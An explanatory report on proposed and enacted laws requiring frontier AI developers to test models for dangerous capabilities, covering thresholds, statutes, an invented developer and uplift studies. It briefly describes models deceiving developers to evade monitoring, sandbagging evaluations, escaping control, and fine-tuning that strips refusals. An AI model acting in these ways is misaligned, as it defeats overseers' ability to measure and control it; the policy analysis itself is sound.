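# Laws requiring AI developers to test their models regularly for dangerous capabilities

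## What would a law on regular capability testing require?

A testing mandate is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to test AI models for abilities that could help cause mass harm. It would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level. The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A tester might check whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, or whether it can break into a well-defended computer network without human direction. Some developers already run such tests voluntarily, while others do little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US, European and voluntary rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

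A law on regular capability testing would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to test them again after release, either on fixed dates or whenever a trigger occurred, such as a major update. Its drafters would have to decide which developers it covers, which capabilities they must test for, when and how often they must test, who does the testing, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result.

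### The technical terms

Training computation is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. US state laws usually set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is a total, though people often mistake it for a speed. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach it.

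Training produces the model's weights, the huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without the developer's permission or filters. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, someone else who has the weights may fine-tune it to stop refusing.

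Internal deployment means a developer's own use of a model it has not released, typically for writing code or doing research. It can last for months, and a law that imposes duties only when a model is released does not cover it.

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to do so. A safeguard is anything that stops people from misusing that capability, such as refusals, filters or limits on who gets access. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester has learned something about its safeguards but doesn't yet know whether it could give the explanation. To measure the capability, testers need elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, added tools or extra training.

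### One developer, from training to retesting

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, took in $700 million last year and is about to train a new model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers models above 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier obligations on firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A testing mandate with the same two thresholds would cover Tarn in full. If Tarn's revenue were $400 million, it would avoid the heavier obligations while training the same model. Thresholds like these are easy to check, but they measure the size of the developer and the training run, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

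Next, Tarn needs to know what to test for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its surroundings and keep copies of itself running. The paper also recommends testing propensity, meaning whether a model is inclined to do harm with the abilities it has. A mandate that names only capabilities would leave those tests out. Even if Tarn's law names biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, it still has to define what counts as dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. Tarn would therefore have to compare people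 who have the model with people who have a library and a search engine, rather than just record that the model answers questions about viruses.

A regular mandate differs most from a one-off check in its timing. Tarn's training run takes five months. Developers commonly save a copy of a model partway through training, called a checkpoint, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the law might require assessments at that stage, before a dangerous ability can spread. After training, Tarn's engineers use the model on the company's own software for two months. A law that starts at release would not yet require a test. Shevlane and colleagues think that internal use could also call for testing beforehand, since a coding assistant that can slip subtle flaws into software endangers its own developer first. They also raise the possibility of a minimum testing period before release, which would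 guarantee outsiders enough time with the model.

Tarn releases the model in January. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, "e.g., every 3 months", and again before any large update. On that schedule, Tarn would have to retest in April. But in March it connects the model to a web browser and a tool for running code, which may require an earlier retest. That depends on whether the change counts as "large", a term Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge would need a more precise definition. Shevlane and colleagues offer two possible measures: the amount of additional training as a share of the original, or the improvement on standard performance tests. Adding the tools involves no additional training, so only the second measure could count it as a large update.

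Tarn's own staff know the model best and have the most access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace internal testing. But the staff work for a company that wants to sell the model, so a law can also bring in outside researchers, a hired evaluator who judges whether release is safe, or government testers. The United States already has a government tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to evaluate models from five companies before release, according to CSIS. The law also needs to set the terms of outside testing, because an evaluator with four days and an ordinary customer account can do much less than one with four weeks and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow outside testing can create false assurance, which may be worse than openly having no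 outside testing.

The law would also have to specify who sees the results. Full publication would let independent scientists find mistakes in Tarn's methods. But it could also show attackers what is now possible, and published test questions can be used to train a more dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues add that rivals who learn from Tarn's results that they are falling behind may cut their own safety work to catch up. The obvious compromise is to give a regulator the full report and the public a redacted one, but this works only if someone other than Tarn can challenge the redactions.

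Finally, a law may or may not restrict what a developer does after a dangerous result. If it penalizes developers only for failing to test, Tarn may find something alarming, report it and carry on. Anderljung and colleagues propose a four-step scale that ties a model's permitted uses to its test results. A model with no severe risk faces no extra restrictions. If testers find nothing but remain notably unsure, the developer monitors the model closely for a period, perhaps 12 months. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds strong safeguards, which may include identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If nobody can confidently reduce a model's severe risks, the developer does not release it, protects its weights from theft and considers deleting them.

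In January Tarn's testers found no dangerous capabilities but were unsure. The April retest shows that the model, with its new tools, can carry out most of a network intrusion without help. That moves the model up a step, and Tarn tightens access within days. Tarn can do this because it kept the weights on its own servers. If it had published them in January, it could have done very little about the retest's finding.

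### Four duties that sound alike

Politicians and companies use "safety testing" to mean several different obligations, and only one requires someone outside the company to measure how dangerous the model is.

To publish a framework, a developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and posts the document on its website. In US laws and bills, catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from certain kinds of model behavior. California requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the frameworks must also cover risks from internal use. Reporting what the assessments found is a separate duty. California lets developers choose their tests but requires a report before release. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the role of any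 outside evaluators.

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer obeyed the law and followed its own framework. In an independent evaluation, an outsider judges how dangerous the model is, whatever the framework says. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a proposed amendment, separates the two. Its annual audit expressly excludes the developer's risk report, which goes instead to an evaluator who must state any disagreement with it.

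Tarn can satisfy a law that requires only the framework, the report and the audit without anyone learning much about its model. In its framework, Tarn promises to give each new model a 200-question multiple-choice virology exam and to treat a score of 80 percent as a warning. It tests the version it intends to sell, which it has fine-tuned to refuse risky questions. The model declines to answer 70 questions and gets 116 right, so Tarn publishes a score of 58 percent, well below the threshold. The auditor confirms that Tarn gave the promised exam, applied the promised threshold and published on time.

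Those statements are all true, but Tarn counted 70 refusals as wrong answers. The model scored 89 percent on the 130 questions it answered. Even with the scoring corrected, a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether the model could coach a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, including failed cultures and contaminated samples. The auditor had no reason to raise these problems because the audit concerned Tarn's conduct. An independent evaluator could have asked for a version of the model that does not refuse and chosen a harder test.

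There is still a respectable case for requiring only disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislature that had written Tarn's virology exam into law would now be enforcing a bad exam. Publication can also help by itself, because a virologist who read Tarn's framework might notice the flaw and say so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a bargain of this type, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain power to verify the companies' claims. It also says that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

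*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the law may be enforceable only in fairly egregious cases. Tarn's case would not be one of them. The worry about outdated rules is a sound objection to fixing particular tests in a statute, but a weaker objection to independent evaluation, because a legislature can require a qualified outsider to examine the model and let that outsider choose the tests. The law cannot guarantee that the outsider will find every dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but "not sufficient", and they list too much faith in the results among its dangers.

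### From proposals to statutes

The idea took its present form in 2023, partly through the work of people employed by the companies such a law would regulate. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged policymakers to require external audits of both highly capable models and their developers' risk assessments. They also wanted regulation to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. In July, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators, and enforcement that might include licenses for the riskiest work. They cautioned that evaluation methods were immature and that government action taken too early could lock in poor requirements.

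In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, leading companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have 20 signatories by CSIS's count. The European Union enacted its AI Act that year, requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, either themselves or through outsiders. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which, according to Lawfare, combined mandatory third-party audits with shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report informed SB 53.

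In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to SB 53 that developers retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before the final text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a similar requirement, which legislators also removed, after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Illinois kept a requirement for outside review in the law it passed in 2026.

As of early December 2026, three US states have frontier AI laws, but none requires an independent evaluation. Massachusetts could be the first, but Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the provision is stuck in negotiations between the two chambers and will lapse if they do not agree by January 5. At the federal level, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary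 accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the White House expects those auditors to "monitor model safety", which could equally mean a compliance audit or an independent evaluation. Congress has three stronger proposals before it, one of which is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

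## Which developers and which capabilities would be covered?

California, New York and Illinois differ on audits, but they use the same definition of the harm that developers must look for. The European Union uses a longer list of harms and sets no minimum number of victims. All four leave it mostly to developers to work out how to measure these harms, and decide which developers to cover mainly by how much computation went into training.

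### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

California was the first to write the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size. "Use" includes what the developer's own staff do with the model, and "storage" includes keeping weights on a server where a thief could copy them.

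The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A nerve-agent release that put 60 people in intensive care and killed nobody would therefore qualify. Earlier drafts of US bills had set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to CSIS. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), which copies California's definition, does not count falls in share prices as property damage. An attack that did $300 million of damage to a payments company and reduced its market value by $5 billion would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold.

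All the harm must arise "from a single incident". A model that helped swindlers take $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners would cause $2 billion in losses, but a court might treat this as 100,000 incidents rather than one.

The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
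- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute then excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model made no material contribution, and information that people can already find in substantially similar form. The last exclusion matters most to a tester. The other source must be something "other than a foundation model", so Tarn, the invented company from the previous section, could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same recipe. But suppose Tarn's model takes facts from twenty open papers, puts them in the right order and corrects a beginner's mistakes along the way. The statute does not settle whether the exclusion protects Tarn when the facts are public but the coaching is not. A tester who checks only whether each answer appears online will miss this problem.

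The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definition almost word for word. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, changes that definition by replacing "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available" and by adding cyber weapons to the weapons that a model must not help build.

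The second change extends coverage to cyberattacks in which people supervise the model. The three state laws count a cyberattack only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model. A criminal gang that uses a model to find flaws and write malicious code, but approves every step itself, may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the attack shuts down a dozen hospitals. The federal wording covers this case because the model has helped to develop a cyber weapon.

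### The EU's systemic risks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, so it covers a model that helps a criminal gang carry out cyberattacks, even if the gang supervises the model closely. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, has no counterpart in the US definitions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies, has used the same four risks to assess five developers' frameworks.

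Signatories must also look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, but the chapter sets no death toll or dollar figure. Developers therefore have more room to dispute what counts than they do under California's threshold of 50 casualties, but the definition can cover harms that build up over months, such as the pensioners' losses. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission announced that it would begin enforcing the Act's binding duties on providers of advanced models on August 2.

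### From a legal harm to a test

No test can directly measure whether an AI model would cause "more than 50 deaths", so someone has to work backward from that harm. They start with a threat model, a specific account of who would do what with the AI model. They then derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that account becomes plausible, and choose tasks that show whether the AI model has reached it.

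California requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. The Massachusetts Senate amendment of July 2026 would go further by making developers publish their main threat models and explain how each model's observed abilities relate to them. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That report, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies.

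**Biological weapons.** The harm is a released pathogen that kills or seriously sickens more than 50 people. Many kinds of people could try to cause it. Meta's framework, which METR quotes, describes small groups with low or moderate skills who learn to do complex laboratory work reliably, and a well-resourced group of experts who make an existing agent more harmful. Suppose Tarn chooses the small, less skilled group as its threat model.

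Tarn could borrow Anthropic's threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's equivalent compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Like California's exclusion for public information, the 2021 baseline keeps today's rival chatbots out of the comparison, so developers can't defend their models by arguing that rival models offer the same help.

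Finally, Tarn has to choose a task for the test. When Anthropic assessed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in early 2025, it ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Tarn could recruit 80 science graduates, give half of them the model, and ask everyone to complete a harmless procedure that requires the same laboratory skills. If 4 of the 40 people without the model succeed and 10 of the 40 with it do, Tarn has to decide whether the model helped "significantly". Neither the statute nor the threshold gives a number, so Tarn has to pick one, preferably before it sees the results.

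The choice of threat model can determine a test's result before the test is run. A model that is useless to beginners but saves a trained virologist a year of work would pass Tarn's trial. Microsoft's framework covers both kinds of user, but it rates helping an existing expert with a known weapon as a medium risk and meaningfully helping a moderately skilled person with the same weapon as a high risk.

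For **cyberattacks**, the harm is $1 billion of damage from one incident, perhaps an attack on software that hundreds of hospitals share. The EU code divides cyberattacks into stages that a tester can use: finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, using that code in a real operation, and repeating the attack against many targets.

Under California's definition, a model would meet the threshold if it could complete those stages with nobody meaningfully in charge. Tarn could build a realistic copy of a hospital network, give the model a single goal and no hints, and count how often it takes over the central server. Suppose the model succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts on its own, but in 14 of 20 when a novice operator may give it two hints per attempt. Tarn would then rate the capability as weak if the threat is an unsupervised attack, but strong if the threat is an amateur with a powerful tool,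 which the EU code covers and the state laws may not.

Neither result is in dollars, so to get from a captured server to $1 billion, Tarn still has to estimate how many hospitals run the software, how quickly they could repair it, and how much each day without it would cost them. Those estimates may be off by a factor of ten, which is a good reason to require developers to publish them.

### The candidate capabilities

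The table shows where each capability appears. The last column counts the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Capability | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU code | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN assistance | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Cyberattack | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | 10 |
| Automating AI research | No | Listed as a source of risk | 6 |
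| Evading control | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Yes | 2 |

The counts involve some judgment. Cohere's framework mentions malware but has no broader cyber category, so the table leaves it out. The five frameworks under "evading control" include Microsoft's, which covers advanced autonomy, and the coding company Magic's, which covers a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

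**CBRN assistance** has the widest support for coverage. OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models, released in 2024, as a medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. According to METR, OpenAI judged in early 2025 that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, so these findings are best read as a minimum for current capabilities. Support is narrower for covering radiological and nuclear weapons, which the statutes name but the OpenAI and Meta frameworks that METR compared leave out.

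**Cyberattack** is the capability with the most striking recent evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House, which opposed AI regulation, to briefly consider some form of government review before release. Finding flaws is only the first stage of an attack, but an attacker needs only one that still works, so defenders have to repair every serious flaw.

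**Automating AI research** does not directly kill anyone, which may be why the three state laws leave it out. METR describes the threat as a model that speeds up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert. If Tarn's model can do this, less time will pass between a reassuring test and a much more dangerous successor. Under the Massachusetts Senate amendment, independent evaluators would have to assess how far a model can automate AI research, and whether this raises other catastrophic risks or makes them harder to monitor. The EU code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that may create a systemic risk, and mentions autonomous improvement of AI models under loss of control.

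**Evading control** first appeared in US legislation in California's SB 53, and the other states followed. The laws handle deception separately. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report a critical safety incident. Developers don't have to report deception that occurs inside a test designed to provoke it. This exemption is sensible, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests, but the public may then learn of the behavior only from the developer's summary.

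Deception can also make the tests for all the other capabilities unreliable. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. If Tarn's model can do that, its 1 success in 20 on the hospital network may understate its ability. Testers therefore have a reason to check for deception before trusting a low score on any other capability.

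**Large-scale manipulation** appears in the EU code and in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. It fits the US definition badly, because deceiving voters does not cause deaths in a single incident. The harm is also hard to test for. A tester can measure whether a conversation with the model shifts the opinions of 500 volunteers, but predicting an election result from that requires many assumptions, because rival campaigns, newspapers and neighbors are also persuading people.

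### A short list or a long one?

The main argument for a short list is that the tests would be better. Each capability needs its own threat models, specialists and tasks, and designing a good pathogen test takes different expertise from building a mock hospital network. A developer told to test for ten capabilities may test for all of them badly. A short list is also easier to enforce. A court can determine whether Tarn tested for help with nerve agents, but it would struggle to determine whether Tarn had adequately considered risks to "society as a whole". A bill with a short list is also more likely to pass, since CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed while modest ones have become law.

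Supporters of a longer list can answer that a fixed list reflects the dangers people worried about when it was drafted. When legislators wrote the state laws, for example, they pictured a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, so the laws may not cover a criminal who uses a model to carry one out. Capabilities can also become dangerous in combination. The EU code lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk, including long-term planning, tool use and self-replication, and most of them would be harmless alone. The staffing problem may be manageable too, because the Massachusetts amendment lets a developer hire several evaluators, each for a different category of risk.

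The EU code seems to have the better structure, with a short list of risks that developers must always assess and a duty to look for others. The list should include CBRN assistance, cyberattacks with or without a human in charge, and evading control. It should also include automating AI research, because that affects how long every other test result stays valid. The case for a mandatory threshold on manipulation is weaker, at least until testers can connect what they measure to the harm. If manipulation were left off the list, developers would still have to look for it under the open-ended duty.

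### Computation thresholds

Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so with a computation threshold they can tell early whether the law will apply to them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can check who is covered.

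The European Union's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The US laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and count later fine-tuning toward the total. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds as of May 2026 and three above the higher one: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By that count, California's law would cover two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

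That count is probably too low. The three models do not include Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the White House, or any model from Google. This is probably because outsiders cannot estimate how much computation went into many recent models, rather than because Anthropic and Google trained small ones. If only the developer can check whether a model meets the threshold, the rule depends on the developer reporting honestly.

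The EU's threshold, by contrast, may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and creating a procedure for developers to rebut the presumption.

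The Commission has been slow to revise the threshold. In October 2025 its research arm published six reports that considered safety benchmarks and a model's reach as well as computation (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described by LexisNexis (*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

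Raising the computation threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but it might also exclude dangerous ones. Training methods improve, so each year a developer can reach a given level of ability with less computation. A threshold raised to exclude ordinary models will therefore also exclude some capable models that were trained with less computation.

### Revenue, spending and capability

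New York's original act defined large developers by computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced that definition with California's, which uses a $500 million revenue test for heavier duties. A revenue test spares universities and startups, and makes it more likely that a covered company can afford good testing.

But the figure is the company's total revenue, including that of its affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. A large supermarket chain that trained its own frontier model would have to meet every duty. A laboratory with $20 billion from investors and no product on sale would be exempt from the heavier duties, however capable its models.

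The US House of Representatives bill mostly fixes this by also looking at spending. It defines a large developer as one that, over 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For "very large" developers, the top tier, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would still not be covered, but fairly modest sales would bring it under the bill. One odd flaw is that the bill tells the regulator to account for efficiency gains in algorithms and hardware, which would usually justify lower thresholds, but only allows it to raise them.

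An alternative is to cover models based on what they can do. *Article 51* allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The difficulty is that a regulator needs test results to know that a model is dangerous enough to require tests. It can get around this by running cheap screening tests on many models or watching public benchmarks, but both take staff and work best on models that developers have already released.

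An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but covering those developers would still have required a new law. Legislators dropped this provision, and the final text instead includes a finding that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

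### Two companies that test the thresholds

Suppose a company called Wren, which earns $30 million a year, spends $6 million and 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a model that can break into networks as well as Tarn's model can. This is plausible. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million, although CSIS notes that the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher.

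Another invented company, Odell, sells security software, earns $600 million a year, and trains no models from scratch. It downloads an open model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then spends about $1.5 million on fine-tuning, using 10^24 FLOP, to remove the model's refusals and improve its hacking skills.

| Rule | Wren's cheap model | Odell's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Out | Out, because Odell did not use 10^26 FLOP itself |
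| Illinois: same figures, looser wording | Out | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act: 10^26 FLOP, revenue and AI spending | Out | Out of the "large" tier, unless Odell spends $1 billion on AI |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP or designation | In only if the Commission designates it | Probably out |
| Michigan bill: $5 million for the model and $100 million for all models in 12 months | In only if Wren's other development spending is very large | Out |

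Wren escapes every automatic rule except possibly Michigan's pending bill, which CSIS thinks was aimed at models like R1. An early New York draft set a lower bar for distilled models, meaning small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Legislators dropped this provision, and CSIS sees a good reason for that, because the next cheap and powerful model may come from a different technique. Of the five rules, only designation depends directly on what Wren's model can do. But if Wren publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, thousands of people could copy it before the Commission designates it.

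Whether Odell is covered depends on small differences in wording. California's law includes the original training run in a frontier model's computation, so Odell's fine-tuned version may well count as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation, and Odell used 0.5 percent of it. Illinois defines the developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the technical specification, which leaves more room to argue that the original run counts toward Odell's total.

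In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Odell that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 67 times what it used. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the fraction as an indicative criterion for whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a modification that uses little computation can also do this. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned open models on fairly modest data sets and quickly changed what the models could do.

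A law covering every company that fine-tunes a model would include thousands of harmless projects, so it makes more sense to require testing from whoever publishes the weights. Before publication, that developer could fine-tune its own model as a company like Odell might, removing the refusals and adding specialist data, and test the result. It could anticipate the obvious data sets, though not every one. The EU code supports this approach by treating versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model that developers must assess. The FRONTIER Act also supports it, by counting the release of weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. The approach works only if the law covers the original developer. If Odell had started from Wren's model, the state laws would not have required either company to test anything.

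## How is a dangerous-capability test run, and what can it show?

Once a developer such as Tarn has a threat model, a threshold and a set of tasks, testers try to get the model to perform the tasks as well as it can. They measure the results against what people achieve without the model, then compare the difference with the threshold. They test separately whether the safeguards hold.

### From threat model to verdict

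Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in unusual detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested whether an unreleased model at Amazon could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In three of their four threat models, a lone attacker with a little scientific training and $7,500 wants to cause at least 100 casualties. In the fourth, a smuggler tries to obtain and move nuclear material. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

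Each participant had to write an attack plan. Some had only internet search, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The study could therefore measure how much the model helped with both starting and improving a plan. At least four specialists rated each plan on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether its author had used the model.

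Gupta and colleagues set their main threshold in advance. The model had to raise a rating by at least 10 percent of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met it. But the specialists found expert-level instruction in every domain, from 19 percent of the model-assisted biological plans to 69 percent of the chemical ones. A test for expert-level instruction alone would have flagged all four domains, while the comparison with internet search flagged only one. A statute that only requires testing for "CBRN assistance" would allow a developer to use either test.

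How hard testers should work to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the threat model. In a trial with novices, clumsy prompting is part of what the trial measures. When the model works alone, the testers do the prompting, and they usually turn off filters and allow long runs.

The baseline matters just as much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's Beam model and the other used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. It is reasonable to measure how much Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, but a rival model's answers don't count as public information in California, so even a much larger trial of this design would not help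 a developer there.

Comparing a result with a threshold often takes judgment as well as arithmetic. Anthropic has one threshold for models that can help people with basic technical backgrounds, and a higher one for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Mythos 5.1 model meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, agrees but notes that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

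In a safeguard test, testers assume the model has a dangerous capability and check whether its protections would stop someone from using it. For example, Anthropic (2026) checked its protections against records of three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and a filter in its coding product would have blocked two. These results are useful to a regulator, but they don't measure how capable the models are.

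Developers can easily blur the two tests. After the radiological result, Amazon added protective training and updated its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. The retest is good evidence that the protections worked against people like the participants, but weaker evidence that the model has lost the ability. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the earlier result would matter more.

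### Novices in a laboratory

Nobody in the Amazon study carried out a plan, so the specialists' ratings were predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had no instructor or written protocols. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

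Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The people with models did somewhat better on individual parts of the work. 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

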